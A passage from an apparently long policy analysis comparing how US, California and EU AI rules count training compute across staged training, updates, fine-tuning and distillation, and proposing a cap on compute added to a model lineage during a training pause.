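| 3 | Disputed: probably no report | New covered model; the company is responsible | Disputed: probably no duties for the company | Company is a provider with systemic-risk duties |
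| 4 | No report | Not covered | Not a frontier model | Ordinary duties only. Disputed if one company made both models |

Twelve of the twenty outcomes are disputed. The rules are clearest when one company trains one model, and least clear when a second company does the later training.

### Case 1: two stages, one developer

The model in case 1 exceeds 10²⁶ only if both stages count toward one total. Under SB 53 they do, and the model crosses the threshold when the reinforcement learning is two-thirds done. SB 1047 probably gives the same result, although the developer could argue that "initial training" ended with pretraining. The reinforcement learning exactly reaches the bill's fine-tuning threshold, but that makes no difference because the base model wasn't covered.

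The proposed US rule leaves unclear whether a report is required, because neither stage alone uses enough compute to reach the threshold. The wording of the 2023 order, reproduced in the government archive GovInfo, suggests that it is required.

In the EU, the model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold an eighth of the way through pretraining, so the reinforcement learning doesn't affect whether it is covered. The reinforcement learning matters in California but not in the EU because the EU threshold is lower, not because the two count compute differently. For a model trained with a tenth of the compute, it would decide the outcome in the EU too.

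### Case 2: ten updates by the original developer

All four rules cover the original model, so the updates can only change what the developer has to do next.

BIS's proposal is inconsistent about when a company can stop filing. BIS wrote in the explanatory text in the Federal Register that a company would keep filing until it had reported "no additions, updates, or changes" for seven quarters. The rule itself required only seven statements that the company had no "applicable activities", meaning no training run above 10²⁶ and no new large computing cluster. Suppose the developer makes one update per quarter and treats each as a separate run. Under the rule's text, it could file seven of these statements while training the first seven updates, then make the last three without filing anything. Under the explanatory text, each update would presumably be a change to report.

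Under SB 1047, the developer would have remained responsible whether the updates counted separately or together. Each update uses less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so counted separately it produces a derivative. If consecutive updates count together, every second one produces a new covered model, and the developer would have needed a new written safety protocol before starting training. Either way, the developer would have had to assess the risk of critical harm before releasing each version.

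Under SB 53, whether an update needs a report depends on the developer's own framework. The third and seventh updates need reports if the test is 25% growth since the last report, but none do if the test is 25% growth in a single update.

In the EU, the updates belong to the same model, and the developer apparently doesn't have to notify the European Commission again. The Commission tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, but doesn't tell those above it to do the same. A provider that hadn't planned the updates could therefore report 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and eventually reach 4.0 × 10²⁶ without correcting the figure. It must still keep assessing the model's risks, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

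### Case 2 again: ten updates by another company

When another company makes the updates, the resulting model is identical, but responsibility for it is much less clear. Depending on the rule and how it is read, that company's duties begin at the first, second, fourth or sixth update, or never.

The second update brings the total to 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold. If each update counts separately, the company never becomes a developer, and the original developer remains responsible for all ten versions.

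The fourth update matters in the EU because four updates total 40% of the original compute, while three total only 30%. The guidelines compare "the modification" with "the original model" and don't explain how to treat a series of modifications. If each update counts separately, the company stays at or below 10% every time. If the updates are counted together, the company becomes a provider at the fourth, and its later updates would presumably belong to the lifecycle of its own model. A company that couldn't find out or estimate the original compute would become a provider at the first update, because that update alone is six times the fallback limit.

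By the sixth update, the company has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations of its own, which makes it a frontier developer under SB 53 even if the original developer's compute doesn't count toward the threshold. If it planned all ten updates from the start, it qualifies from the first update, because the law also counts compute that a company intends to use. If all its training of the model counts as one run, the company would also have to report to BIS at the sixth update, though it would have to give notice earlier if it had planned that far ahead.

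### Splitting training into small runs

A company could also divide its training deliberately to stay below a threshold. Suppose it wants to add 2 × 10²⁶ operations to the model in case 2 without taking on any duties, and that each rule has the reading most favorable to it:

| Rule | How the company could split the work |
|---|---|
| Proposed US reporting rule | Two runs of 10²⁶ |
| SB 1047 | Seven rounds of fine-tuning, each below 3 × 10²⁵ |
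| SB 53 | Not possible alone; two companies could do 10²⁶ each |
| EU guidelines | Three modifications, each a third of the original compute |

The EU rule is looser still if "the original model" can mean the version just before each modification. The limit then rises with every round, because each version can have a third more compute than the last. After eight rounds at the one-third limit, the model's total compute would be almost ten times what it was at the start.

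Splitting training into rounds is easy because developers save copies of a model throughout training and can restart from any of them. They also have other reasons to train this way, such as testing each version and selling it while they work on the next. An official who saw ten updates of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP couldn't tell from the numbers whether the company was avoiding a threshold or following an ordinary release schedule.

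MIRI asked BIS to collect information about cloud customers whose compute use fell below the reporting threshold, since they could be trying to evade it. This would help BIS find the separate runs, but BIS would still need a rule for adding their compute together.

Cumulative counting prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting training over time, as SB 53 and the EU's rule for a provider's own model show. It doesn't necessarily prevent several companies from dividing the work. The text of SB 1047 in AGORA partly addressed this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two firms that planned their fine-tuning together might have counted as one developer. The definitions in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) have no such phrase, and the EU's rule on contractors doesn't cover two outside companies that cooperate with each other.

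### Case 3: one large addition to an open model

SB 1047 and the EU guidelines both make the second company responsible in case 3, because the compute it adds exceeds both limits. SB 1047's limit is fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while the EU's is a third of the base model's compute, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this case. SB 1047's limit is stricter for every base model above 10²⁶ FLOP, because the EU's limit is then more than 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

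Both results depend on the assumed chip prices. At those prices, the base model costs about $169 million, but it would have cost less than $100 million if chips had rented for less than about $1.19 an hour when its training started. SB 1047 would then not have covered it, and the fine-tuning threshold would not have applied.

The EU result depends on an estimate of another firm's compute. If the base model took more than 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 12.5% above the estimate, the addition is less than a third of the base model's compute. With the permitted 30% error in both figures, the true share could be from 20% to 70%. If the company didn't know the base model's compute, the fallback limit would apply, and its addition is more than 13 times that limit.

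The modified model is a frontier model under SB 53, with a total of 1.65 × 10²⁶ operations, but the company probably isn't a frontier developer because it used only 4.5 × 10²⁵ of them. The proposed US rule probably doesn't cover the company either, because BIS included no provision for counting the original firm's compute as the company's. The 2023 order was less favorable to the company because it had no separate test of how much compute the company itself had used.

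### Case 4: a small model with a large teacher

The four rules come closest to agreeing on case 4, although it is also where they leave out the most compute. The work behind the small model totals 3.07 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model's own training is less than 2% of that. None of the four rules counts the teacher's training. Under the EU rules the total is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the private outputs, and the model would still be below 10²⁵ even if that estimate were 30% too low. Only the rescinded export rule of January 2025 would have counted everything, provided the teacher was a closed model.

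Suppose the company instead makes the small model by deleting most of the teacher's parameters and training what remains with the same 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SB 53 would count the compute used for the "preceding foundation model", and the EU's clause on reused parameters would have the same effect. The total would be about 3.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP under either rule, even though the two small models might be equally capable.

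If the same company made the teacher, the small model might also be classified as having systemic risk under the EU's lifecycle rule. The annex weakens this argument somewhat, because it excludes the teacher's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". That wording suggests the drafters expected a distilled model to have its own compute total.

### Compute above the threshold

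In case 1, the last 10²⁵ operations bring the developer under SB 53. In case 2, the original developer adds twenty times as many operations, doubling the model's training compute, but the model stays in the same class under all four rules and the developer might not have to publish anything new. Further compute has a large effect only when it makes another company responsible.

This is mostly by design. Heim and Koessler wanted a threshold to serve as a first filter, and a model at 2 × 10²⁶ has already been through it. Later duties depend on other things, such as a new release, a safety incident or the developer's own view of what counts as a substantial change. The drawback is that a regulator may know that a model crossed the threshold but not how far above it the model has since gone.

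It also means that changing the threshold can matter more than changing how compute is counted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June, although McCandlish expects this lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

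A threshold of 10²⁵ would settle many of the disputes in the table. Both stages in case 1 exceed it separately, so the developer would have to report to BIS under either reading. Each update in case 2 also exceeds it. So does the addition in case 3, which means the second company would clearly be a frontier developer under SB 53. But the same disputes would arise for models trained with a tenth of the compute, and the small model in case 4 would still be below the threshold.

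## Which counting rule would work in a training pause

Under the laws compared so far, a developer that crosses a threshold mostly takes on extra duties, while a training pause would prohibit training above the threshold. A developer that undercounts its compute under California's SB 53 can still publish the required document late, but one that undercounts during a pause will already have done the training the pause was supposed to prevent.

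Governments would also have to decide how to treat models that already exceed the limit. They could order these models off the market, forbid all further training of them, or allow a limited amount. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a treaty that would allow limited further training. The treaty would cap new models at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop people from using models whose parameters anyone can download, but feasible to stop them from modifying those models heavily.

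Unlike a reporting law, a training pause needs a date when counting starts and a limit on how much compute developers may add after that date.

### Six tests for a pause rule

A counting rule that defines a pause should pass these tests:

- The start date is clear. Anyone can separate the compute spent before the pause from the compute spent after it, even for a run that was half finished on the day.
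- Splitting the work gains nothing. Ten small runs on one model count the same as a single large one.
- Moving the work gains nothing. The count continues when a subsidiary, a contractor or an unrelated company takes over the training.
- The answer comes before the run. A developer can work out whether a planned run is legal from facts it already has.
- Outsiders can check the count. A developer has much more to gain from a wrong number under a ban than under a reporting law.
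- Maintenance remains possible. While people keep using a model, its developer needs to repair security flaws and train it to refuse newly discovered kinds of misuse.

Allowing compute for maintenance conflicts with the other requirements, because a developer can spend the same compute on making the model more capable. A generous allowance would be risky, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10% more compute.

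### The existing rules used as bans

A per-run limit, like the one in the proposed US reporting rule, would be the easiest to apply, because the developer only has to estimate the size of its next run and compare it with the limit. But it wouldn't work for a pause. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a developer could legally do ten runs of 9 × 10²⁵ on the same model, adding 9 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

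SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold comes closest to a cap on added compute. It counts operations added to an existing model, and its limit of 3 × 10²⁵ doesn't grow with that model's size. But the bill never said whether successive rounds of fine-tuning add up. It also applied the threshold only to base models above 10²⁶ operations, which would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models by the company's own account. The limit is also high for a pause, since it is nearly as much as Cursor's estimated share of the compute used to train Composer 2.5.

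SB 53 keeps a running total of the compute used to train a model, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting training into separate runs. If a pause banned any training that took this total past 10²⁶, the developer of the 3 × 10²⁶ model could not train it at all, even to repair a security flaw. A rival whose model took 5 × 10²⁵ could still double that model's compute. Anyone could also use the latest methods to train a new model from scratch up to 10²⁶, which would leave a good deal of room for replacing the largest models.

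The EU rule that totals the compute for a provider's own model has the same drawback, at a threshold ten times lower. Its list of what to count is the most detailed in any of these rules, and a pause could use most of it. But the provider supplies the numbers, with a permitted error of 30%.

The one-third rule for outside modifiers would make a very weak ban. It allows another 10²⁶ FLOP on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as California's entire threshold. The allowance is also largest for the largest models, which are presumably the ones a pause is most meant to restrict.

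| Rule, if used as a ban | Start date | Splitting | Moving the work | Answer before the run | Outside checks | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run limit | Unclear for runs in progress | Fails | Fails | Yes | Easiest, one run at a time | Ample room |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning limit | None | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for a single round | Yearly outside audit | Ample room |
| SB 53's total | None; counts from pretraining | Passes | Partly | Yes, if the model's history is known | Weak; no duty to report compute | None above the line |
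| EU total | None; counts from pretraining | Passes | Partly | Yes, by estimate | Self-estimates that officials can review | None above the line |
| EU one-third rule | None; counts from the original model | Unclear | Unclear | Only if the original total is known | Self-estimates that officials can review | Too much on large models |

### What the pause drafts count

Pause proposals have mostly focused on total training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four set compute limits, and only Scher and colleagues' draft forbids post-training above a stated amount. Miotti's treaty draft would regulate post-training, but the survey gives no number for it.

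Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval in advance.

The draft agreement solves some problems that existing laws leave open. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer can't avoid the lower limit by calling its work more pretraining. Developers must count either their actual operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce the count.

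The draft is less clear about whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, and lists reinforcement learning as an example, but doesn't mention generation. In the first worked example of reinforcement learning, where the model learned from every rollout, learning took 9.6 × 10²² FLOP and generation took another 3.2 × 10²². That round is legal if only learning counts, but banned if generation counts too.

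Developers would at least know before they started whether a run could go ahead. For a run above 10²² FLOP, the draft requires developers to submit a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing. During training, the coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a halt if the model's abilities look worrying.

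The main weakness is that the limits apply to each run. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that people could keep post-training older models "up to" the lower limit, which sounds like a total for each model, but the treaty text has no clause that adds runs together. Inspectors could refuse a second or third run of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model, but they have no authority over runs below 10²². A developer could therefore do a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ on one model, nine times the post-training limit in total, without filing a report. A thousand H100 chips at 50% utilisation could do this in three weeks. The coalition could invoke the draft's ban on activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, but it would then have to argue about the purpose of the work instead of pointing to a number.

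*Keep the Future Human* (2023) has the opposite strengths. In its example of a pause, the US government would tell companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The count for a fine-tuned model includes the compute used to train the base model, fine-tune it and prepare any data used in the fine-tuning. For a distilled model, the count also includes the training of the larger model. The small model in case 4 would therefore count as more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with at most 7 × 10²⁴ under the four rules in the comparison. But the count is a lifetime total with no start date, so the developer of a 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP model could add another 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP during the pause.

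*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would enforce its limit through hardware. Governments would restrict who can obtain the chips, or have large clusters configured so that only authorized operators can exceed a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* lists its limit as 10²⁵ FLOP. A control on one cluster doesn't count the training a model received on another, so officials would still need a record of each model's earlier training.

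### A cap on compute added since the pause date

A better rule would combine parts of these texts. It would cap the total compute that anyone adds to a model lineage from the pause date onward at a fixed amount, like SB 1047's. It would add up that compute much as SB 53 does and use a list like the EU's to determine what counts. All of a new model's training would count as added compute. Governments could set a higher cap for new models than for old ones, as Scher and colleagues do, because 10²³ FLOP of further training on a frontier model is likely to produce something more dangerous than 10²³ FLOP of training from scratch.

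To set the starting point, developers would register every model they had on the pause date, including half-trained ones. They wouldn't have to hand over the parameters, because a digital fingerprint of each file (a short code that changes if any parameter changes) would be enough to recognize the model later. All of an unregistered model's compute would count as added, so developers would gain nothing by hiding one.

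The EU list needs two changes to work in a training pause. It should count the compute used to generate synthetic data even if the data is published, or a developer could escape the cap by posting its rollouts online. It should also count the compute used to train teacher and reward models after the pause begins. If a teacher was trained before the pause, only the compute used to generate new training text with it would count.

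For example, a closed model might have used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the pause date. The rule's cap would be 10²³ FLOP, Scher and colleagues' figure for post-training.

| Month | Work | Added compute | Total since the pause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The developer trains the model to refuse a new kind of dangerous request | 10²¹ | 10²¹ | Legal |
| March | The developer runs reinforcement learning on programming, with the model learning from one rollout in ten | 4.2 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10²² | Legal |
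| June | A second company fine-tunes the model on its own documents | 3 × 10²² | 7.3 × 10²² | Legal |
| September | The developer wants to repeat the March round | 4.2 × 10²² | 1.15 × 10²³ | Forbidden |

In September the developer may still add 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, enough for a smaller round. Under Scher and colleagues' per-run limit, all four jobs would be legal unless an inspector objected. A ban based on SB 53's total would have stopped the January repair. The one-third rule would have let the second company use a thousand times the cap.

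The list of what counts matters as much as the cap here. If only learning counted, each round of reinforcement learning would add about 10²² FLOP, the September total would be about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and the developer could go ahead.

The developer needs to know in September what the second company did in June. The developer of a closed model controls access to the parameters, so it can require this reporting by contract. Tracking fine-tuning is much harder for an open model. Ten thousand strangers who each used 10¹⁹ FLOP for fine-tuning would together use up the whole allowance, and none of them would know when it ran out. For open models, it would be fairer to count only the compute behind each version, and to add two branches' compute together when someone merges them or trains one on the other's outputs. I wouldn't use that rule for closed models, because a developer could train fifty branches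 up to the cap and keep the best one.

### Checking added compute from outside

To check the total training compute of a model lineage, an outsider has to determine how much computing a company did, how much of it was training, and which model the training changed.

The amount of compute is the easiest part to verify. MIRI argues that outsiders can verify a model's total training compute by monitoring AI chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. They would update the register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

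Monitoring would then begin by distinguishing training from the ordinary running of existing models. Scher and colleagues hope to do this with tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which the coalition would still have to develop. Until it does, inspectors would need continuous physical access.

Rollouts make the separation harder because they resemble ordinary answers to users. In the March round above, generation was 77% of the compute. An inspector at the training cluster could count the rollouts that arrived as training data, but nine out of ten were discarded before reaching it. A regulator might have to assume that developers discard a certain share of rollouts unless their records show otherwise.

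Company-wide compute accounts are too imprecise to enforce a cap of 10²³ FLOP. For a company running 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hoped to achieve is about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, or 750 times the cap, so auditors would have to examine individual computing jobs.

Governments could make that easier by confining permitted training to small, designated clusters. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 10²³ FLOP takes about 28,000 chip-hours, or 39 chips for a month. If inspectors assumed peak speed, they wouldn't need to estimate utilisation, and a developer using 16-bit arithmetic couldn't exceed the cap on those chips. But reinforcement learning that ran at 5–20% of peak speed would get only that fraction of the nominal allowance.

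The fingerprints would help connect training with a model. An auditor could compare the files a company uses to serve customers with the register and request a training record for any file that had changed. This wouldn't reveal models that the company kept hidden, so finding those would still depend on monitoring the chips.

Small clusters are the largest gap in enforcement. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. The same chips would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, which makes that limit much easier to break in secret. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

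Some of the people who could inspect individual jobs may soon be in place. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that his company, Anthropic, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. They could verify added compute only if their access included records of training jobs.

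### Objections to the cap

Better methods would weaken any fixed cap over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and adds that the recent trend appears much faster. At threefold a year, 10²³ FLOP would achieve after two years what takes 9 × 10²³ today. To hold ability constant, governments would have to cut the cap to about 10²² FLOP by then, which 16 H100s at full speed can reach in a week. Further cuts would eventually make the cap too low to enforce.

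Scher and colleagues therefore combine their limits with restrictions on AI research. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately, for up to 30 days without further approval. Without such restrictions, a cap on added compute would delay capability gains but couldn't keep capabilities fixed for many years. Restricting research is far more intrusive than counting operations, and people who would accept a cap might well reject the research restrictions.

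No one knows what number to choose, either. MIRI describes its limits as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. The relation between compute and ability is even less certain for post-training than for pretraining. Scher and colleagues also chose 10²³ FLOP in 2025 with that year's models in mind, and the same amount of training may achieve more on a stronger base model.

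The cap also wouldn't limit gains from better tools or longer reasoning, which take no training. *Keep the Future Human* adds a separate limit of 10²⁰ operations per second on how fast a company runs its models, which is about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed.

If compute used before the pause doesn't count, every developer has a reason to train as much as possible before the pause starts. Governments could set the baseline at the date they announce the pause, but companies would probably anticipate the announcement.

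Developers would object that the cap is too tight. It is less than 1/300 of the compute Cursor seems to have used for Composer 2.5, and a company that updates its model several times a day could reach it quickly. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. One run can mix safety training with other work, so it would be safer for inspectors to approve each exception before the run than to let developers decide afterwards which of their work was maintenance.

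### Limits on something other than a model's compute

Under Amodei's plan, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models' parameters and improve its alignment work.

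Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of these measures. In his group's model, a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid automation, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that a pause covering only pretraining would leave most progress unaffected. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

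A waiting period avoids counting operations but has a similar problem with splitting. Anthropic's wait applies after it trains "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". If a developer improves one model through twenty small rounds of reinforcement learning, each round may advance the frontier too little to trigger the wait. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day version would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. He assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

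*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating all of a company's compute together. The simplest version is a temporary pause during which a company must use all its compute to serve outside customers. Nobody has to trace a model's lineage or add up training runs, and a company gains nothing by splitting a run. But the company also can't do any maintenance on its models. It could also save its customers' conversations during the pause and train on them afterward, when that data would already have been generated.

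A looser version reserves, for example, 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company publishes. On 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, the remaining 5% is still nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, which a company could put into a single model. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress is too fast.

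In Congress, the most obvious place for a cap on added compute is the SAFE AI Act draft, which proposes limits on development inputs. The draft would have companies "specify" the limits they must obey. Without a common list, each company might propose its own way of counting, much as large developers in California decide for themselves when a model is substantially modified.

Hashim and colleagues note that under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If a cap counted only compute used after that, companies would have 18 months to train models that the rule would then treat as already existing. Congress could avoid this by starting the count on the day the law passed and enforcing the cap once the regulator was ready.
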